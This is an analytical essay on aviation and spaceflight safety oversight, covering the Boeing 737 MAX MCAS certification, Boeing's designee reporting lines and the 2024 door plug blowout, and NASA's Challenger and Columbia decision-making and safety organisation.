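Boeing disputed this account in a September 2020 letter to the committee. It said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, using its name and expressly calling it new. It also pointed out that the 2013 team had decided to keep the name. The House staff accept that Boeing did not hide the software's existence and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. They reply that Boeing left out the plan for describing MCAS externally. In the letter, Boeing answers the charge of concealment fairly well, but it does not explain why employees chose a description to reduce scrutiny, or why a person acting for the FAA agreed.

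Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests of an MCAS failure during a wind-up turn. One test pilot, with help from another crew member, reacted in about four seconds. A second test pilot took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether to classify the failure as hazardous, assuming trained pilots who knew about the system would respond quickly, or as catastrophic, because some might not.

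The slow response directly challenged the assumption on which the hazard class depended, although one early simulator session does not establish how airline pilots would behave, and a wind-up turn is not part of a normal flight. Boeing repeated this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies of them. Boeing could find no record of sending any of these documents to the FAA. According to the same documents, the hazardous rating depended on training pilots to recognise the fault. Boeing nevertheless went on to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, which made the fault harder to recognise.

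Two of the engineers' questions came close to predicting the crashes. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether MCAS checked the reading. The same person raised concerns in June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft. When someone in that email discussion asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

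That is what later happened to the Lion Air crew. But participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 concluded that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign, because other systems would also react and MCAS's effect was small in comparison. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

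The AOA Disagree alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. It did not work on the MAX, and the House staff criticise Boeing for not being transparent about the fault.

No specific rule required Boeing or its authorized representatives to report the engineers' concerns or the slow simulator response. Representatives could find, on the FAA's behalf, that a design complied with the regulations without telling the agency about their own doubts. A reporting duty would have covered the simulator result, which Boeing had already recorded as catastrophic, but it would not have helped with the engineer who thought that MCAS shut down and so would have seen nothing to report.

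Boeing's managers were also poorly informed. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that when he approved the design of MCAS, he did not know that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also said he had not known about the 10-second response. So the FAA could not have relied on Boeing's senior managers to report these problems.

### What different parts of the FAA knew

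Some of the information the FAA needed reached the agency but not the right officials. On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which dealt with the manuals and pilot training. He asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, saying that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the House staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

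The FAA's test pilots, by contrast, knew about the change when they flew the MAX that summer, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Boeing's redesign plan had included simulator sessions and flights with them. But the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not hear about the change, as Courthouse News reported from the inspector general's 2020 timeline. The people who had to judge MCAS's safety analysis or decide what pilots should learn about it therefore did not know how it now worked.

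Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and the test pilots' knowledge partly supports this. But Boeing did not put the change into the documents that the certification engineers used. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the modifications, including the large increase in MCAS's power. The JATR also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the expansion to lower speeds. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that even some of the last flight tests of the control systems, in late 2016, used the older and weaker version.

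The FAA could still have caught the change in the safety analyses, which it had at first kept the authority to approve. MCAS fell under two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the flight-control computer, each with its own analysis. Boeing submitted the stabilizer analysis in November 2016. In December the FAA accepted the submission and delegated approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the computer analysis because some information needed correcting, but at the same time it delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

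FAA staff and Boeing also wrote 88 issue papers on particular features of the aircraft for discussion during certification, but none was specifically about MCAS. The JATR thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had understood the software, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. The panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot did not counter.

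The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes. The Columbian reports that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. The safety assessment that Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that limitations in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Stricter enforcement of the existing process would therefore not have been enough to prevent this.

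### What Boeing and the FAA knew between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash on 29 October 2018, Boeing and the FAA could not treat a false MCAS activation as a theoretical problem. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The directive described the repeated nose-down movements that a faulty sensor could cause, and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. This remedy was useful, but neither the bulletin nor the directive mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the software to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

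On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. Boeing acknowledged in the presentation that formal certification records did not contain this reasoning. On 30 January 2019, three months after the crash, Boeing still maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the training manuals.

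In a draft dated 8 February, the FAA's Boeing office reviewed how it had certified MCAS. The office found gaps in the information Boeing had provided, and said that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone. Yet it identified no "noncompliances", and the FAA never finalised the review. If the draft was right, Boeing could meet the rules with a safety assessment that an outsider could not properly check.

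The FAA also carried out a risk analysis using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The House staff, writing with hindsight, criticize it under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety", but the FAA did not need hindsight to know that one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Leaving the MAX in service made sense only if another sensor failure was unlikely before Boeing fixed the software, or if pilots could reliably cope with one. The Lion Air crash had already given the FAA reason to doubt that pilots could.

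Boeing was working under FAA supervision to redesign the software by 12 April 2019, according to Insurance Journal. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March, 33 days before that target. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after every other civil aviation authority had. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

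## Whom Boeing's safety designees and quality inspectors answer to

Boeing's designees are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it while they make a finding for the FAA, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that examined Boeing in 2023 and early 2024. The rest of the time they are ordinary employees, and a Boeing manager decides their pay and promotion. On the 737 MAX, several designees knew of a worrying simulator result that Boeing has no record of sending to the FAA. Answering to a Boeing manager gave them little encouragement to go outside the company, though that doesn't prove why there is no record.

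Boeing's quality inspectors do not act for the FAA at all. They answer only to Boeing.

### How the ODA programme changed the reporting line

Before the ODA programme, the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, and each had a contact at the agency to consult when unsure whether a design met a regulation. The manufacturer paid these engineers, so the older system also had a conflict of interest. But the FAA chose them, and its staff could learn through regular dealings whose judgement to trust.

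Under the ODA programme, Boeing chose and managed the designees itself, and company advisers stood between them and the FAA.

| | Individual designees, before the ODA programme | Boeing's ODA unit, during the 737 MAX programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the designee | The FAA | Boeing |
| Who paid | The manufacturer | Boeing |
| Who appraised the work | The manufacturer for the ordinary job, the FAA for work on its behalf | Boeing, with FAA audits of the unit |
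| Who could end the role | The FAA, by withdrawing the appointment, or the manufacturer, by moving or dismissing the employee | Boeing |
| Whom the designee asked first | An FAA contact | A company adviser |

The FAA made the change partly to reduce the number of queries its staff handled. There were about 63 designees for each engineer in the FAA's Boeing office, so even one question a month from each designee would have given every engineer about three to answer each working day. Many would have been routine, and an experienced colleague could have settled them faster. But the adviser who filters out the routine questions also decides which ones are serious, and the adviser works for the company whose design is under review.

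According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a designee with a question or difficulty first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical matters, and only to better understand a compliance method that the FAA had already documented. The designee then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The review found that these requirements hindered direct communication and "may prevent" designees from freely raising concerns.

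This finding is milder than a claim that Boeing forbade its designees to talk to the FAA, but the exception was narrow. A designee could ask how to apply an agreed method, whereas the engineers' most important doubts about MCAS were about whether the design itself was safe. The summary also meant that anyone who called the FAA had to tell the company.

Some of the problems came from Boeing's own procedures rather than from the ODA programme in general. Other companies put their rules for designees in a single manual, but Boeing's manual referred readers to other internal documents. It also barred designees from recommending approval of flight-test reports when the FAA had kept the authority to approve them, though designees at other companies could make such recommendations. The reviewers recommended that designees be able to contact the FAA's technical experts directly, without fear of reprisal,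 but did not propose a return to individual appointments.

### What surveys of designees and FAA staff can show

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its designees about undue pressure, meaning employer pressure that interferes with the decisions they make for the regulator. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

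These figures are high for people whose job is to be independent, but they are hard to interpret. They may be too high because designees with a grievance were more likely to respond, or too low because designees who feared consequences were reluctant to tell their employer so, even in a survey. Designees may also have seen interference where there was none. Some of the people the 2024 panel interviewed said that designees mistook discussion for interference when an argument over compliance became heated. Designees who feel pressure may also still make the right decision.

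The FAA surveyed its own staff about safety culture in 2019 and 2020, but only 25 per cent responded, too few to show much about the workforce as a whole. For example, if 60 per cent of respondents had reported a problem, the true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if no non-respondents agreed, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. The usual margin of error does not cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that the respondents were a random sample.

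Boeing's survey is still useful because even a little undue pressure matters. One designee can approve a document on which an aircraft's safety depends, so the FAA would have had a problem even if only a few designees felt unable to refuse approval. There is also independent evidence of this pressure. The FAA's Boeing office interviewed designees, made a formal finding about undue pressure and required corrective action. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of such pressure on the MAX programme and said that conflicting priorities might be the cause.

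### The 2015 settlement

Boeing and the FAA had already tried to protect the unit's independence. In December 2015 they settled a group of enforcement cases, and one of the terms barred the leaders of Boeing's ODA unit from advocating the company's position. During the MAX programme, the unit's lead administrator was also the vice president for safety, security and compliance in Boeing's airliner business. A person in that post could easily start defending Boeing's position to the FAA instead of explaining the rules to the company.

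The ban restrained the unit's leaders when they spoke to the FAA, but it did not stop managers elsewhere in the company from pressuring individual designees. Boeing carried out its survey less than a year after the settlement. Without a comparable figure from before 2015, the 39 per cent can't show whether the problem had improved or got worse, but it does show that the settlement had not solved it.

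The FAA (2020) alleged that from November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two ODA units in South Carolina, where Boeing builds the 787, reported to managers who did not hold approved positions in the ODA structure. It also alleged that between September 2018 and May 2019, managers from outside the structure put undue pressure on designees or interfered with their work. A separate allegation concerned the inspection of one 787-9 in February 2020, almost a year after the second MAX crash. If the allegations are right, Boeing was not following even the reporting line that the FAA had approved.

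In both South Carolina cases, the FAA found that the designees had made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing their airworthiness certificates, despite the pressure. These findings are the best evidence that individual integrity can make up for a bad reporting line, but they are limited. Designees who resist pressure are more likely to complain about it than designees who give in, so the FAA would find it much harder to learn of a case in which the pressure worked.

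As part of the settlement, Boeing's airliner business also pledged to introduce a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards before they cause accidents. When the FAA asked for comments on such systems in 2009, Boeing had supported the principles but said it expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be "small". It preferred that companies adopt the systems voluntarily, so that the FAA would not need to regulate. The FAA accepted the airliner business's system in 2020, about five years after the pledge and after both crashes.

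### The 2020 law and Boeing's reorganisation

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 103 required the expert panel, which had to judge whether Boeing could make "reasonable and appropriate decisions" on the FAA's behalf. Section 102 required the FAA to start writing a rule that large manufacturers must have an SMS. The section also required a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority.

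The FAA proposed such a rule in January 2023. Boeing's published safety policy then included the phrase "we make safety our top priority", which the company replaced in August 2023 with "safety is our foundation". The panel pointed out the change but acknowledged that it may be hard to regulate how a company puts such a phrase into practice. Neither version gives much guidance to a manager who has to choose between a delivery date and a designee's objection.

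Boeing made more substantial changes to its organisation. In 2019 it moved all its engineers under the chief engineer, who reports directly to the chief executive, so they no longer answered to the heads of the businesses. The same year, it set up an online portal called Speak Up, where employees could confidentially report safety concerns and designees could report undue pressure. In 2021 it separated the administration of the ODA unit from the design engineers and the business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson to advise designees with concerns about their work.

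The unit was now part of the office of the chief aerospace safety officer, a post Boeing created in 2021. This officer reports to the chief engineer. The new reporting line therefore bypasses the managers who sell and deliver aircraft but still runs up through the executive responsible for engineering.

The reorganisation went some way towards the wider independence that the Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended. The reviewers wanted manufacturers to have a safety group separate from the design organisation, with the authority to change designs. They could not tell whether Boeing had such a group during the MAX programme. Each Boeing system team assessed the safety of the system it designed. A designee who reviewed that assessment might have been the first person outside the team to question its assumptions.

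### What the expert panel found in 2024

The panel began work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each at least an hour long.

It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs. Some designees said that their managers treated them differently after they raised concerns, or that they received new assignments they hadn't asked for. Seeing this happen to a colleague can put pressure on a designee even if no manager orders anyone to approve an unsafe design.

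Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed also still described the old reporting structure, more than a year after Boeing had announced the new one.

The annual audit of each engineering designee had a similar flaw. FAA rules require Boeing to check how well its designees perform their work for the agency. Boeing included the designee's company supervisor in this audit, though the supervisor also had authority over the designee's pay and career. If an engineer refused to approve a design the supervisor preferred, the supervisor could then help judge whether the refusal was good work. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people with that authority from the audit.

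Executive pay gave managers little reason to side with designees. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. Executives also had to complete SMS training to qualify for their long-term awards, but completing a course is weak evidence that they protected anyone's independence. The panel noted that Boeing might have changed the formula for 2023.

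The FAA had a reporting-line problem too. Its employees described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the designees and the FAA team supervising them, without consulting either. This undermines designees more than a difficult supervisor does, because they have less reason to resist pressure if they can't count on the FAA to back their decisions. The panel recommended a policy requiring FAA managers to consult the supervising team before deciding a disputed point.

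FAA staff also put designees in an awkward position by sometimes asking them about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. The panel told the FAA to stop. This is understandable, because designees who become general informants will lose their colleagues' trust, and some colleagues already hesitated to discuss compliance with them. But stopping these requests could also reduce the information the FAA receives, and one complaint about the MAX programme was that too little reached it. A short list of matters that designees must always report would protect that trust and keep the FAA informed better than leaving it to rely on friendly conversations.

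The panel's evidence has limits. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. The panel found that retaliation remained possible and that some designees believed it had happened, but it gave no count of those who had suffered it, so the report does not establish how common it was. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of how well the company's reforms were protecting the unit's decisions. Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring whether the reforms worked.

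In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency said it was tracking the completion of each one.

### The 2025 interference case

The clearest test of the reorganisation came while the panel was still at work. The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit had pressed a designee to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the designee had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. This was one of the violations between September 2023 and February 2024 for which the FAA proposed fines in September 2025.

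Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties and continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

A single case cannot show how often designees were pressured, and the FAA did not say whether this one gave in. But the pressure came at least two years after Boeing had separated the unit from its business side, and by then Boeing had also given designees a reporting portal and an ombudsperson. The person applying the pressure did not need to be the designee's manager. Moving the unit to another part of the company changes who writes a designee's appraisal, but the designee still works alongside people who have to deliver aircraft.

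### How inspectors missed the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an exit the airline does not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts needed to secure the plug had been missing before the flight.

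The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the door plug's missing bolts to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 18 September 2023, workers there opened the plug to repair rivets on the fuselage, but nobody created the record Boeing required. Someone closed the plug the next day. Boeing's procedures reserved that task for specialist technicians, none of whom were working at the time. Because there was no record of the opening, no quality inspector checked that the plug had been closed properly.

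Alaska Airlines received the aircraft about three months before the accident. Without its bolts, the plug crept upwards over 154 flights before it came away, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

This failure differed from the pressure on designees because no inspector knew there was anything to inspect. Production staff had to create a record to trigger the inspection, and when they didn't, no inspection took place. Even an inspector who reported directly to the chief executive would have missed the plug. The FAA had been in much the same position with MCAS, when it relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were significant.

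Independence might have helped earlier, however. According to the NTSB, Boeing's problems with its process for removing parts were "repetitive and systemic", and its record-keeping problems were already known. Inspectors could not have inspected this aircraft better without the record, but a quality department with the power to make the factory stop and fix the process might have prevented the accident. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* concludes that Boeing's management was responsible. AirlineRatings' *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout* (2025) quotes the final report, which it dates to 10 July 2025, as finding that Boeing failed to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight.

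Factory workers who noticed such problems had no reliable way to report them. The expert panel that the FAA convened found that many employees doubted that the Speak Up portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently enter those reports into the SMS, so the panel could not verify that anyone tracked and resolved them. The managers who decided an employee's pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate that employee's safety report. Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA ran a separate reporting programme in Washington state, but not all of Boeing's other sites had one.

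Boeing's safety management system should have detected the pattern even if individual reports did not reach the right people. The NTSB found that the system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not actively look for risks and reduce them. The system was voluntary and had no formal FAA oversight. Boeing had asked for this kind of arrangement in 2009, arguing that voluntary adoption would make regulation unnecessary.

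The board also found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing address the repeated failures in its parts-removal process. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's later findings support this view. When it proposed its fines in 2025, the agency cited hundreds of quality-system violations at the Renton factory and at the Kansas plant of Boeing's fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The violations covered a period that began in September 2023, the month workers opened the plug.

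## How NASA's safety staff came to depend on the programmes they checked

Boeing at least has a separate regulator in the FAA, but no outside regulator had to approve a space shuttle launch. NASA set the technical requirements, hired the companies that built the vehicle, flew it and decided when it was safe to fly. Any independent check had to come from inside the agency, and many of the people who might have provided one worked for the managers they were checking or got their budgets from them. Seven astronauts died when the shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, and seven more died when Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003.

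This dependence began before the shuttle. In the early 1960s, the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, which had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw.

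### The O-ring warnings before Challenger

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas that got past both rings could destroy the vehicle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the problem back to a 1977 test. In that test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the second ring unable to seal.

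Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" in October 1977. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to more senior managers in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to either memo.

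Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and moved the joint to Criticality 1, the class for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Most of the problem reports continued to list the joint as having a backup, even five weeks after the accident.

The damage then became more common. Inspectors found it in these joints once in the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Nobody at NASA analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the Commission that his staff had the data, which "just jumps off the page" when properly assembled.

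In 1985, after a related joint suffered much worse damage than anyone had predicted, Marshall placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant the shuttle should not fly until someone had dealt with the problem. The Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, had both imposed the constraint and waived it for six consecutive flights. His office did not tell the shuttle programme's managers about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to.

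### The call on the eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall below freezing overnight. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past the first ring on that flight than on any other.

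In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

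Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it, but Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his "engineering hat". Four managers then agreed to recommend launching.

The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and soot had also leaked on another flight at 75°F. But Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, and Lund testified that this time the company had been trying to prove that they would not work. Because the data were inconclusive, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers' views, "to accommodate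 a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him.

At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to warn him that bad weather might delay recovery of the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the issue was settled and was one for his own level of management. The launch director said afterwards that he would not have launched had he known of the 53°F limit.

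### Where the safety staff stood

Nobody thought to invite safety, reliability or quality assurance staff to the call. They also had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Commission realised only after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

Inviting Bunn to the call might not have helped much. He reported to Marshall's director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware and was also Hardy's boss. If Bunn had sided with Thiokol's engineers, he would have been contradicting his own supervisor's deputy. At the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA prepared shuttles for launch, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for that preparation. NASA's chief engineer had overall charge of safety from headquarters, but of his 20 staff, one spent a quarter of his time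 on shuttle reliability and quality and another spent a tenth.

The Commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. Independence alone would not have been enough, because safety staff themselves weakened the reporting of problems. Bunn admitted that his staff, who already had the data on O-ring damage, kept putting the wrong criticality on the problem reports. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, which ran the shuttle programme, had himself submitted the change that ended the requirement for project offices to report flight safety problems to the programme's managers. He later explained that the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational.

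### How far managers and engineers disagreed about the risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

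By the time Columbia broke up, the shuttle had flown 113 times with two fatal accidents, or one for every 56 or 57 flights, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. If each flight had carried an independent risk of 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses in 113 flights would have been about 31 per cent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in 1.6 million. The managers' figure was not a serious estimate, and the engineers' was, if anything, slightly optimistic.

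Estimates of the chance that a main engine would fail did not divide as neatly between engineers and managers. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Four estimates prove little, but the two lowest came from the people who ran the programme and the company that sold it the engines. Rocketdyne's engineers shared their employer's view of its product despite their technical training.

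Feynman was just as critical of how NASA reasoned from past flights. In one test, an O-ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as the worst erosion in flight, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the designers never meant the beam to crack.

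### What NASA changed after Challenger

The Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but its head could not direct the safety staff at the field centres, who still depended on programmes and centres for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced by Columbia's final flight in 2003.

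NASA's safety checks grew weaker in the 1990s. The agency cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent over the decade, according to Warwick in *Flight International*. From 1996 it handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and cut its own mandatory inspection points by more than half. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a largely external body that Congress had created after the 1967 fire, reviewed the new contract that year and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team told NASA that its safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

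### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external tank 81.7 seconds after liftoff and breached the left wing, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair after landing. A piece from the same part of the tank had come off two flights earlier, but NASA still flew the next mission. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of its mission management team privately called the reasoning for that earlier decision "lousy".

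NASA engineers and contractors formed a team to assess the damage and asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers refused because they believed the pictures were unnecessary. The Board observed that the team then had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Thiokol's engineers had been in much the same position in 1986.

The team's other evidence was poor. Boeing engineers in Houston estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. They had recently taken over the work from a more experienced group in California, and this was their first mission without that group's guidance. The shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase the risk. No safety officer questioned the analysis. The original briefing on it lasted 40 minutes, but the version that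 reached the mission's managers lasted three.

Safety staff attended the meetings this time but were largely silent. The Board blamed this on their lack of resources and technical capacity independent of the shuttle programme. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme's budget determined how much checking it got, and safety staff depended on the programmes for their livelihoods. At Johnson, one division chief advised the shuttle programme manager on safety, represented the centre and ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so in that review he was in effect assessing his own work.

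In its chapter on these arrangements, the Board argues that money and schedule can influence people without anyone intending it, and that safety staff who cannot do their own analysis will lose arguments to programme staff who know more. It names no safety officer who wanted to object but kept quiet to protect a budget. The lack of independent analysis seems to explain Columbia better than the influence of money and schedule, because a safety officer with secure funding but no engineers would still have had no analysis to set against Crater's results.

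### Vaughan's explanation and the question of culture

*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that the Commission's account has dominated writing about the Challenger accident. In that account, managers knew of a hazard and failed to pass it on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that the people who worked on the boosters were mostly following NASA's rules and did not believe they were gambling with lives.

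Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers find something the design did not predict, such as a scorched O-ring, analyse it, decide that it falls within a tolerable limit, and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they come to expect the scorching, and they judge the next, slightly worse case against this new standard instead of the original design. Each step looks reasonable, and only someone who compares the current standard with the original design can see how far it has moved. Pressure to keep flying and the scattering of information across a large organisation make that comparison less likely.

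The Board consulted Vaughan, and her account fits the foam strikes closely. It also gives a reason to think that reporting lines matter less than culture. An independent safety officer who sits through the same reviews for years may come to accept the same damage. The advisory panel that approved the 1996 contract was reassured even though it was outside the programme. The Board warned that an organisation's culture can survive reorganisations and changes of staff.

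But her account works less well for the call the night before the launch. Boisjoly and his colleagues had not become used to flying in such cold and objected to it, but managers whose company depended on NASA's business overruled them. Columbia doesn't show that independence failed at NASA either, because the reform after Challenger didn't change who controlled the money. Normalization explains why honest people stopped seeing a danger, but not why the manager who could waive a constraint was the one whose flights it would delay. If Mulloy had needed a waiver from someone with no stake in the schedule, he would have had to justify the scorched rings six times to a person who had not already accepted them. That might not have saved the shuttle, but it would have improved its chances.

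### The independent technical authority

The Board wanted to take control of the technical rules away from the shuttle programme entirely. Warwick quoted one of its members, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would write and maintain the shuttle's technical standards and be responsible for its hazard-reporting systems. Most of its other powers were each meant to correct a particular failure.

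| Proposed power | What had happened without it |
|---|---|
| Grant all waivers of technical standards | Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times. By 2003, 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle had waivers, and NASA had not reviewed more than a third of these in ten years. |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The booster office did not log O-ring erosion with the shuttle programme as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office did not track it from flight to flight. |
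| Analyse trends and risks | Nobody at NASA noticed that O-ring damage had become common. |
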